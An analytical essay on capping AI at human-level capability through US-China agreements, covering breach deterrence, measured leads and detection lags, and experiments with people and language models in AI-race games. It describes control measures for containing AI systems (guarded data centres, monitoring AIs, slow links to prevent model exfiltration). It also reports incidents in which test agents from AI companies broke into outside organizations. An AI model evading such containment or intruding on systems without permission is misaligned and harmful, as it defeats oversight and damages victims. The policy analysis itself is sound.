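Gan's simulation suggests that such a disagreement would be most dangerous in the second half of the range it covers, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, crossing the whole range takes 18 months, but the second half takes only about the last three. Gan assumes that three quarters of the accumulated danger falls in that half. If he is right, a three-month dispute about the meaning of "human level" could last through the most dangerous part of the range.

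The number of AI systems is a further problem, because developers can copy them, unlike people. In their interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox discuss AI that resembles human experts but is cheaper and faster, with a population that doubles once or twice a year. During a five-year pause, that population would grow 32-fold with one doubling a year and about 1,000-fold with two. No single system would exceed the cap, but together they could do what no group of people could. The country with more chips would also have more of these systems. Alexander gives the example of a US economy growing 150 percent a year and a Chinese economy growing 100 percent, which would leave the US economy about nine times larger than the Chinese one after ten years. A human-level cap therefore needs a second limit, on the number of systems, and no number is an obvious place to set it.

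### Rival lines

A ban on automated AI research sets the limit at "none", and it targets the process that could turn a small lead into a decisive one. But developers already use AI to help with their research, so anyone writing a ban would have to decide how much help counts as automation. The AI Futures Project's narrower rule allows companies to automate research only with models that are perhaps nine months old. That avoids the question but introduces another number, and nine months stands out no more than eight or ten.

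A fixed limit on training computation is easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips. Schelling noticed that negotiators tend to settle on round numbers, which gives 10²⁴ operations some prominence, but 10²³ and 10²⁵ are just as round. The parties would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved to keep capability constant. A reader who had worked on the scenario nevertheless argued, in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, for restricting computing power heavily while algorithms continued to improve. He expected this to gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

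Schelling also observed that negotiators are drawn to the status quo. A pause at present capability would benefit from this on the day the parties signed it.

| Line | Does it differ in kind from its neighbours? | How could inspectors find a breach? | How might it erode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level capability | In name, but people define it differently | By testing models in many skills | AI passes people in one skill after another |
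| No automated AI research | Only if AI has no part in research | By watching how companies use their models | Assistance grows into automation |
| 10²⁴ operations per training run | No, although the number is round | By counting chips and checking training records | Better algorithms get more from the same computation |
| Present capability | Yes, on the day of signing | By testing models | The parties start from different levels and dispute which one counts |

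None of these lines is as clear as "no gas". A ban on automated research would have come closest if governments had adopted it before AI began to help researchers.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for stopping at human level is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its six authors include Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario about an uncontrolled race. In Plan A, the United States and China hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040.

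Under the agreement, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. The countries could locate an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. The resulting models are available to everyone in the world. The ceiling then stops at top-expert-dominating AI, which Gan defines as AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Alexander describes it more loosely as AI around the level of top human geniuses. Because AI's abilities vary across fields, a system that surpassed scientists even in its weakest field would probably be far above them in its strongest.

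The authors defend this stopping point mainly on the grounds of control, meaning measures that would keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it wanted to. The systems would stay in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and report anything suspicious to people, while teams of humans and AIs tested the defences. Alexander says none of this would work against superintelligence. He also thinks the techniques that mostly align today's systems might still mostly work on human-level systems. During the pause, very large numbers of these systems would work on making stronger ones safe.

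Plan A therefore has a reason for its stopping point besides the familiar name. But the reason depends on how capable a system the data centres' guards can safely contain, and that limit may be somewhat below or above the ability of the best humans. If so, the safe stopping point would be lower or higher than Plan A's. Inspectors might also discover the limit only after companies had built the systems.

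*A short summary of AI 2040* rejects a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S, as the main plan and predicts that such a pause would eventually fail. Alexander adds that the 1.5 percent of chips the countries failed to find could support a secret programme, which might gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually allow a university-sized computer to train dangerous systems, and inspectors could not then find everyone doing so. He concludes that the agreement has a decade or two to achieve its purpose, much longer than the 18.9 months for which Gan's cap enforces itself.

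### Breaches too small to answer

Wherever the parties draw the line, a rival can test it with a small breach. Political scientists call this salami tactics. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes by Branislav Slantchev, defines it as taking steps too small to trigger the threatened response.

Gan's payoffs (R = 2.5, P = 1.0, S = 0.6) show how much room such a rival has. Racing in response to a full breach costs the injured country R − P = 1.5, while tolerating it costs R − S = 1.9, so the country races. Now suppose that the rival commits only a fraction x of a full breach, and that the cost of tolerating it shrinks in proportion, to 1.9x. If the only possible answer is a full race, the country races only if

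1.9x > 1.5, or x > 0.79.

The injured country does not respond to breaches smaller than about 79 percent of a full one, even if inspectors detect every one of them. If the rival's gain is also proportional to the size of the breach, a breach of 78 percent gives the rival a payoff of 3.05 and leaves the injured country with 1.02, barely more than it would get from a race.

The country can remove this gap by matching the breach, advancing exactly as far beyond the cap as the rival did. If the loss from matching is also proportional to the size of the breach, it is 1.5x, which is less than 1.9x for a breach of any size.

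| Size of breach | Cost of tolerating it | Cost of a full race | Cost of matching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.48 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 1.52 | 1.5 | 1.20 |
| 100% | 1.90 | 1.5 | 1.50 |

Matching deters small breaches as well as large ones. A rival that commits a breach of size x gains 0.7x if the other country fails to match it in time and loses 1.5x otherwise. It therefore complies if the chance of a timely match is at least 32 percent, whatever the size of the breach.

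In practice, small breaches remain harder to deter for three reasons. First, some burdens of responding, such as restarting idle teams and persuading a legislature, don't shrink with the breach. If these add a loss of 0.1, matching a breach of size x is worthwhile only above 25 percent, since matching saves just 0.4x before that loss is counted. Second, small breaches are easier to hide. If inspectors have an 80 percent chance of catching a full breach in time, and the chance falls in proportion to size, the violator gains from any breach below 40 percent. Third, a small lead may do very little harm while a large one does a great deal. If tolerating a breach leads to a loss of 1.9x² and matching it still leads to a loss of 1.5x, matching is worthwhile only above 79 percent.

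The rival must also be able to recognize a matching response as limited. Schelling warned that if a country retaliates at a place and by a method of its own choosing, the other side may not see where the retaliation will stop. A country that answers an oversized training run with one of the same size makes its limit clearer than one that answers with sabotage or a trade ban.

### How a tolerated step becomes the baseline

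Suppose a rival advances in steps of 10 percent and the only possible response is a full race. A government loses 0.19 by tolerating one step and 1.5 by racing, so if it judges each step separately, it never responds. After ten steps it has lost 1.9, more than it would have lost by racing. A government that adds up the steps tolerates seven and races at the eighth, when its total loss reaches 1.52. A rival that foresees this stops after seven.

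The steps are hard to add together because each tolerated step changes what both sides consider normal. In Schelling's account, a party responds to a breach partly because of what it would accept by not responding. Once a country has accepted a step, it has lost much of its case against the current level of capability, and a new government may never have known a different level.

Tolerated steps can also weaken the threat to race. Suppose the injured country would expect half of strategic control in an immediate race, and each step reduces this share by three percentage points. After ten steps it would expect only 20 percent. Racing would then be worth 0.28, less than the 0.6 from waiting. With these numbers it would not race at any of the ten steps, even if it considered their combined effect.

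A conspicuous line helps enforce a cap by changing what a party expects after the first breach. If the injured country tolerates a 10 percent breach, it expects to lose 0.19 if it thinks the breach will go no further, and 1.9 if it is certain that the rival will continue to a full breach. A full race becomes the better response when the country puts the chance of continuation above 77 percent. Crossing a line such as "none" makes continuation seem likely because the rival has no obvious place to stop, whereas slightly exceeding a number may look like a mistake or a single exception. Human-level capability is a weak line because no single skill stands out as the one whose loss to AI would mean that the line had been crossed.

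A party can also weaken a line without crossing it. Schelling suggested that a government wishing to use nuclear weapons could make them seem ordinary, for example by using nuclear explosives to move earth for construction. An AI developer could similarly describe a system that outperforms every expert as just another software tool. Schelling also thought that an agreement to suspend nuclear tests, or even long talks about one, would strengthen the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. Talks about a human-level cap might also make that line more prominent, even before any agreement.

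### Raising the cap together

Two parties may have good reason to raise a cap. Safety research may have made stronger systems less dangerous, or a third country may be catching up. If safety hasn't improved and each party moves a fifth of the way towards a full race, each loses 0.3 on the proportional assumption, the same as if one had breached the cap and the other had matched it. If safety has improved enough, raising the cap leaves both as well off as before or better off.

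Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms raise their limit exactly as fast as safety improves. If one firm runs ahead, the other races until it catches up. If the frontier isn't too far beyond the safe level at that point, both wait for safety to reach them and then return to pacing. Otherwise they keep racing. A series of small breaches, each matched by the other firm, could therefore push the frontier too far for them to return to pacing.

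Firms in the model can see the safe level, so they don't need an obvious stopping point. Governments would have to estimate the safe level, and each could suspect the other of choosing an estimate that suited its own developers. Plan A's rule that both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate makes it harder for either to gain from a change, but it doesn't set how far the ceiling should rise.

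Every change also makes the next one easier to propose. Schelling expected the first use of nuclear weapons in a limited war to lastingly weaken the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. Raising a cap by agreement is less dramatic, but if the parties raise it because the old limit has become inconvenient, neither has much reason to expect the new one to last. Companies have already loosened some of their own safety commitments. The parties could reduce this problem by naming the next stopping point and the safety evidence needed to move there before they leave the current one.

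They should also avoid raising the cap to whatever level a cheating party has reached. If the other party needs a long time to catch up, the cheating party escapes punishment and keeps its lead until then, so it has reason to cheat again. The parties could require it to withdraw the forbidden model before they discuss any increase, although its researchers would still know how they built it.

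## Measurements of leads, catch-up times, breakout speed and detection

Whether a cheating party keeps its lead depends on how fast its rivals catch up and how soon they notice. The models assume values for these quantities, mostly illustrative ones. Researchers have measured some of them, usually from public test scores or companies' own records, and most of the useful figures date from 2026.

### Leads among the top companies

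The Epoch Capabilities Index shows which released model had the best combined test score at any date. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which describes an analysis by Jaeho Lee of the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Between then and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

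Seven weeks is a poor measure of one company's lead over the next, because a model's time on top also ends when its own maker replaces it, and unreleased models aren't counted. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, learned of three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had not released any of them when METR described them publicly on 5 November.

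### How far behind the followers are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, according to Epoch AI. It had earlier estimated the gap at three months. These estimates are sensitive to small changes in scoring. Epoch refits the whole index when it adds models or tests, which can move earlier scores by a few points, according to the data site Globaia.

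The lag is the age of the closed model that an open model matches. It doesn't show how long open developers will need to reach today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60.

Open models may also look better on public tests than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because some companies that host open models for testers run them in a degraded form.

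In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI has fewer of these simulations and gives them less weight. Its results don't show whether open developers can repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

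### What Chinese laboratories could do alone

For a cap between the United States and China, the important followers are the leading Chinese laboratories. The newsletter ChinaTalk puts them six to seven months behind, based mainly on Epoch's estimate of a seven-month average lag. Epoch dates models by public release, so ChinaTalk would add about two months for models that US companies have not released.

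ChinaTalk also considers how far behind Chinese laboratories would be if they couldn't follow the leaders. It starts from IFP's calculation that the top US laboratories, with about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, should have a lead of about 13 months, based on the past relationship between computing power and capability. IFP estimates that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, recovers about 6.5 of those months. The evidence for that figure is scarce and includes experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek with its R1 model.

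ChinaTalk suspects that following is worth somewhat more, because a laboratory that waits a few months can also buy training data more cheaply, copy methods that others have proven, or steal secrets, in addition to distilling. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a shorter lag of three to six months, but cites an estimate by the analyst Saif Khan that the lag could almost double without distillation.

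On these figures, Chinese laboratories would need roughly 6.5 to 13 months to catch up if US laboratories stopped. The lower estimate applies if the Chinese laboratories kept their present pace, and the higher one if distillation has only brought forward progress that their own chips would have produced later. Gan's assumption of 12 months is near the upper end.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably keep its lead. If US companies delayed releases by six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Limits on computing power would shorten the US lead, but by less than one might expect. By IFP's figures, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings, each worth about three months, so a US laboratory that gave up half of its computing power would lose about three months.

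The lag may now be growing. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. The United States has also tightened its chip rules. According to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, rented access abroad supplied almost a quarter of China's AI computing power, and smuggled chips another fifth. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could reach nine months.

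### Chips and algorithms

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which is fourfold growth a year. A footnote in the forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a rough figure of tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, for effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Gan's cap fails at month 10.9 when the doubling time is three months, so it would fail at about month 11 or 12 if a country could keep up tenfold growth during a pause.

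The rate of algorithmic progress is less certain. Estimates of how much the computation needed for a given capability falls each year range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60. The estimates probably differ partly because researchers measure different things. Matching an existing result takes less computation than achieving it first, and a country that breaks out while behind would mostly be matching.

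Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a small unmonitored cluster could train a model at the threshold for the training ban after about four years at their factor of 3. At a factor of 60, it could do so after one year. Training the model would then take 1.7 × 10²² operations, which 16 chips could perform in about 12 days.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

A breakout could also be faster if AI systems did much of the research. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

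The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

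METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. It is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and it saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks and most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

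Employees' own estimates are much higher. Staff who use Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such estimates are unreliable. In a controlled trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI (METR 2026). In a later trial with tools from late 2025, programmers from the first trial were about 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits 4 percent faster, but both results were compatible with no effect (METR 2026). The later trial may understate the benefit because it missed some of the people and tasks that gain most from AI.

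Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues the opposite, using data on work inside two other companies. After he adjusts for unclear tasks and faulty tools, AI systems complete 80 percent of tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on benchmark scores imply tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

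Naam's figures are compatible with METR's, because researchers can gain a lot from an assistant whose mistakes they correct. But Naam's figures suggest that a secret programme would still need many skilled people, each of whom could reveal it.

The next table uses Gan's simple formula for catch-up time to show how faster research would change the response window. It assumes that the follower is six months behind and that only the one-fifth of its progress that comes from its own research speeds up.

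| Speed of the follower's own research | Catch-up time if the leader stops |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.1 months |
| 1.4 times as fast | 10.1 months |
| Twice as fast | 8.2 months |
| 3 times as fast | 6.4 months |

Gan's full simulation already includes some help from AI, so this may count part of the effect twice. A Chinese laboratory with weaker models and fewer chips than Anthropic might also gain less.

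### How soon others would notice

Outsiders can inspect AI companies' internal models if the companies let them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and private information about the pace of progress. METR published its findings in May, about two months after the assessment period ended.

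This arrangement would have serious gaps as a way to monitor a cap. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without public notice. Companies could also redact details, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between them. A rival would therefore have learned little about whether another company had pulled ahead.

Inspectors with good access may still disagree with the developer about whether it has crossed a line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic put the figure just below two and acknowledged that the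 true value might be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. If a cap had set its limit at two, the parties could have argued about that difference for months.

Several accidents in 2026 show how long companies can take to notice what their own systems have done. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI's agents had also carried out another intrusion on 18 June, which the company learned of only in August, six to eleven weeks later. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic may have discovered these incidents before it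 disclosed them, so its delay in noticing them was at most about four months.

These delays are only a rough guide to how long it would take to detect a breach of a cap. The companies owned the systems and the records, and nobody was trying to hide anything. A rival government with less access would probably take longer to find a concealed programme. But an illegal training run lasts much longer than a break-in and uses many chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors would be looking for it.

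### Which conditions the numbers meet

The next table compares these measurements with the conditions from the models. For the detection lag, it uses nine days to four months, which assumes that inspectors would do about as well as the companies did.

| Condition | Limit in the example | Measured value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest detection lag, 10 percent yearly discount rate | 11 years | 9 days to 4 months | Met easily |
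| Longest lag if the game has a 20 percent chance of ending each month | 4 months | 9 days to 4 months | Barely met |
| Longest lag between fierce business rivals, 3 percent yearly risk of disaster | 3.5 months | 9 days to 4 months | Uncertain |
| Shortest response window in Gan's game | 6.89 months | 6.5 to 13 months | Uncertain |

The measured lags are much shorter than patient parties could tolerate, so ordinary repeated play poses little difficulty. Parties can tolerate only shorter lags when decisive AI may be close or a small lead brings most of the profit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that secretly ran at full speed for four months while its rival paced at half speed would gain a two-month lead. That is only slightly longer than the seven weeks the median AI model stays on top, so such a breach might bring no more than companies already win and lose in ordinary competition.

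The measurements do not show whether Gan's condition holds. If Chinese laboratories needed 13 months to catch up, a cap could start and would probably last for a time. If they needed 6.5 months, the burden of monitoring strong enough to deter them would outweigh the cap's benefits.

The cost of monitoring is a guess. If inspectors found a breach after two and a half months on average, about the longest delay that fits the June intrusion, they would be much faster than deterrence requires in Gan's example. But at his assumed price, such monitoring would cost each country 10.8, about seven times what it gains from the cap. Companies pay far less to search their own records than governments would pay to inspect each other's secret sites, and no estimate exists of what those inspections would cost.

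### The value of a decisive lead

The largest gap is the value of winning strategic control, Z. The next table varies Z, which Gan sets at 4, and keeps his other inputs unchanged.

| Value of control (Z) | Chance of timely detection needed | Shortest window that can support the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 4.6 months |
| 4 | 32% | 6.9 months |
| 10 | 54% | 8.7 months |
| 20 | 62% | 6.7 months |

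A more valuable prize makes a breach more tempting, so the parties need better detection. It also makes a safe outcome worth more, so at very high values they would pay for enough monitoring to manage with a shorter window. The cap could start at every value in the table with a catch-up time of 13 months, but only at the lowest value with 6.5 months.

Past leads are weak evidence about Z. GPT-4 was the best model for about a year and OpenAI gained no lasting dominance, which suggests that leads of several months have not been decisive so far. But GPT-4 could do little AI research. A lead in systems that can improve their successors might grow instead of shrinking, and no company has yet held such a lead long enough to show whether it would.

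Governments have not settled how large a lead they want either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks their view is shaped more by fear of losing to China than by test scores, which have consistently put Chinese models months behind. If so, better measurements of the lead would do little to change the payoff US officials expect from breaking a cap.

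## Experiments with people, language models and role-play games

Game-theoretic models assume that each party knows its payoffs and chooses correctly. Experimenters can test whether people choose correctly, because they set the payoffs and pay players according to the results. Most players are students or online volunteers playing for a few pounds or dollars, so their choices are better evidence of how a situation tempts people than of what a particular government would do.

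### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Experimenters usually let chance decide after each round whether the game continues, so the probability of another round serves as the discount factor. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared such games with games of fixed length. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced cheating, by about as much as theory predicts.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) combined data from many such experiments. People cooperated more often when cooperation could be an equilibrium, which for given payoffs requires a high enough discount factor, but many still did not cooperate. Cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was a good choice even for a player who strongly doubted that the other would cooperate.

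In an earlier study, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette followed players as they gained experience. Cooperation fell to low levels where it could not be an equilibrium. Where it could be, it only sometimes prevailed, and it could fail even when cooperating was the better bet against a rival who was equally likely to cooperate or cheat.

This matters for how slowly the parties to a cap can afford to detect a breach. Suppose a party believes with probability p that its rival will follow grim trigger, and otherwise that the rival will race from the start. Each side needs k periods to notice that the other is racing. Complying is the better bet if

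p ≥ (P − S)(1 − δᵏ) / [(P − S)(1 − δᵏ) + R − T + (T − P)δᵏ].

The next table uses Gan's payoffs, monthly periods and a discount factor of 0.97.

| Months before a breach is noticed | Confidence in the rival needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 12 | 13% |
| 24 | 37% |
| 30 | 57% |
| 36 | 88% |

The cap remains an equilibrium for lags of up to 37 months. But a party that gives its rival a 50% chance of complying would race once the lag passed 28 months, and the laboratory results suggest that real players would abandon the cap at even shorter lags. Parties that distrust each other therefore need shorter lags than patient parties can tolerate in theory.

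Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested how the speed of response affects cooperation. Pairs of players earned money continuously over 60 seconds. When they could change their choices at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 percent. When the experimenters divided the 60 seconds into eight periods, players cooperated less than half as much, and in one-shot games they hardly cooperated at all. Cooperation rose steadily as the periods became shorter, and with one-second periods it nearly reached the continuous level. The players knew when the game would end, so by strict backward reasoning they should have cheated throughout. Fearon's doubts about that reasoning seem justified, at least when players can respond quickly.

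People can also fail to coordinate in assurance games, especially in large groups. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, asked groups of 14 to 16 people to choose a number from 1 to 7. Each person's pay rose with the lowest number anyone in the group chose and fell with their own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. Nobody could gain by choosing a lower number if everyone else chose 7, yet by the tenth round 72 percent of the players chose 1. Most pairs who stayed together across rounds reached 7.

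A cap among many developers also depends on its weakest member. Unlike the players in these games, governments can talk, inspect one another and make compliance conditional on others joining. But a government that cheats might end the competition by winning it, while a player who cheats in any of these games gains only for a few rounds.

### A race between two players

The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds a prize for finishing first. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the task. Each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

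Safe development moved a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5. Safe development also earned the player less each round, as the earnings table shows.

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race, including the prize. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and the actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 percent risk. The loser faced no risk and kept the earnings from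 each round.

A single round of this game is what game theorists call Deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are T = 2.4, P = 2.0, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6, so both players earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe. Two players who cared only about one round would have no reason to want a cap.

The risk of a setback changes this because it applies to the whole race. Two players who are always safe each expect 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds, or 59. Two who are always unsafe each expect 50 + 18 = 68, times the chance of avoiding a setback. A player who is always unsafe against a safe rival expects 121.6 times the same chance, and the safe rival gets 5.4. These totals produce a different game at each level of risk. The experiment did not include the 30 percent level.

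| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game over the whole race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

Two players who both stay safe do better than two who both race when the maximum risk exceeds about 13 percent, and better than a player who races while the other stays safe when it exceeds about 51 percent. If players had to choose one course for the whole race, the three groups therefore played either a game in which both players did better by racing or one in which a player who trusted the other to stay safe should have done the same.

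Players could also cheat just once. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who chooses unsafe in one round and safe in the other eight beats an always-safe rival by half a step. The risk of a setback is only 10 percent, so the player expects a payoff of 99.4 instead of 59. Always choosing safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Among the four simple strategies the researchers compared, the only equilibrium at 90 percent was to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Small breaches are tempting in this game because even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, which may not be true of AI.

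### What the players did

From the second round on, players chose unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. The researchers had announced in advance that they expected less unsafe play at 90 percent than at 60. The equal rates are surprising, because two players who always race have an expected payoff four times as high at 60 percent as at 90. The researchers had also expected a player's willingness to gamble, measured before the race, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

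The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses the researchers chose after seeing these results. The clearest pattern in those analyses is that players tended to answer unsafe play with unsafe play, with the odds of an unsafe choice a little more than twice as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. The link is weaker and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance in the statistical model the researchers specified in advance, which gives each pair its own general tendency to play unsafely. Part of the link may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to race anyway.

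The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to do so again. A player's position also partly results from earlier choices, since unsafe development puts a player ahead.

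If the effect is real, it fits the models in which the laggard is the weak point of a cap. But the experiment doesn't test a cap, because the players could not communicate, agree on limits or inspect each other. It also leaves out the shared danger that gives rivals a reason to want a cap. A setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, while an AI catastrophe could hurt the careful side too. The researchers suggest adding commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns in future versions.

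The players were anonymous strangers with an average age of 28, and almost half were from South Africa. Each decided alone within two minutes, whereas a company or government would consult lawyers, engineers and political advisers. Consultation might reduce the reflex to copy a rival, or it might give people who fear the rival more chances to argue for racing.

### Language models in the same race

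Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, which played against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54 percent, and three Google Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

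The next table shows how unsafe play varied with the maximum risk for the five models with published rates at each level. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
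| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models reacted to risk much more than people did, and GPT-5-nano hardly reacted at all. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. This is close to the best joint policy, since two players who always choose unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose safe at 10 percent risk and far worse at 90 percent.

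GPT-5.4-nano and people were unsafe about equally often, but their choices followed different patterns. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice, while it barely helped predict the model's. Like people, Claude Sonnet 5 responded to the rival's last move, but it was unsafe much less often.

People also differed more from one another. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the games into eleven common patterns of play, the human games covered all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe patterns. A simulation that replaced 200 officials with 200 copies of the same model would therefore probably miss most of the disagreement among the officials.

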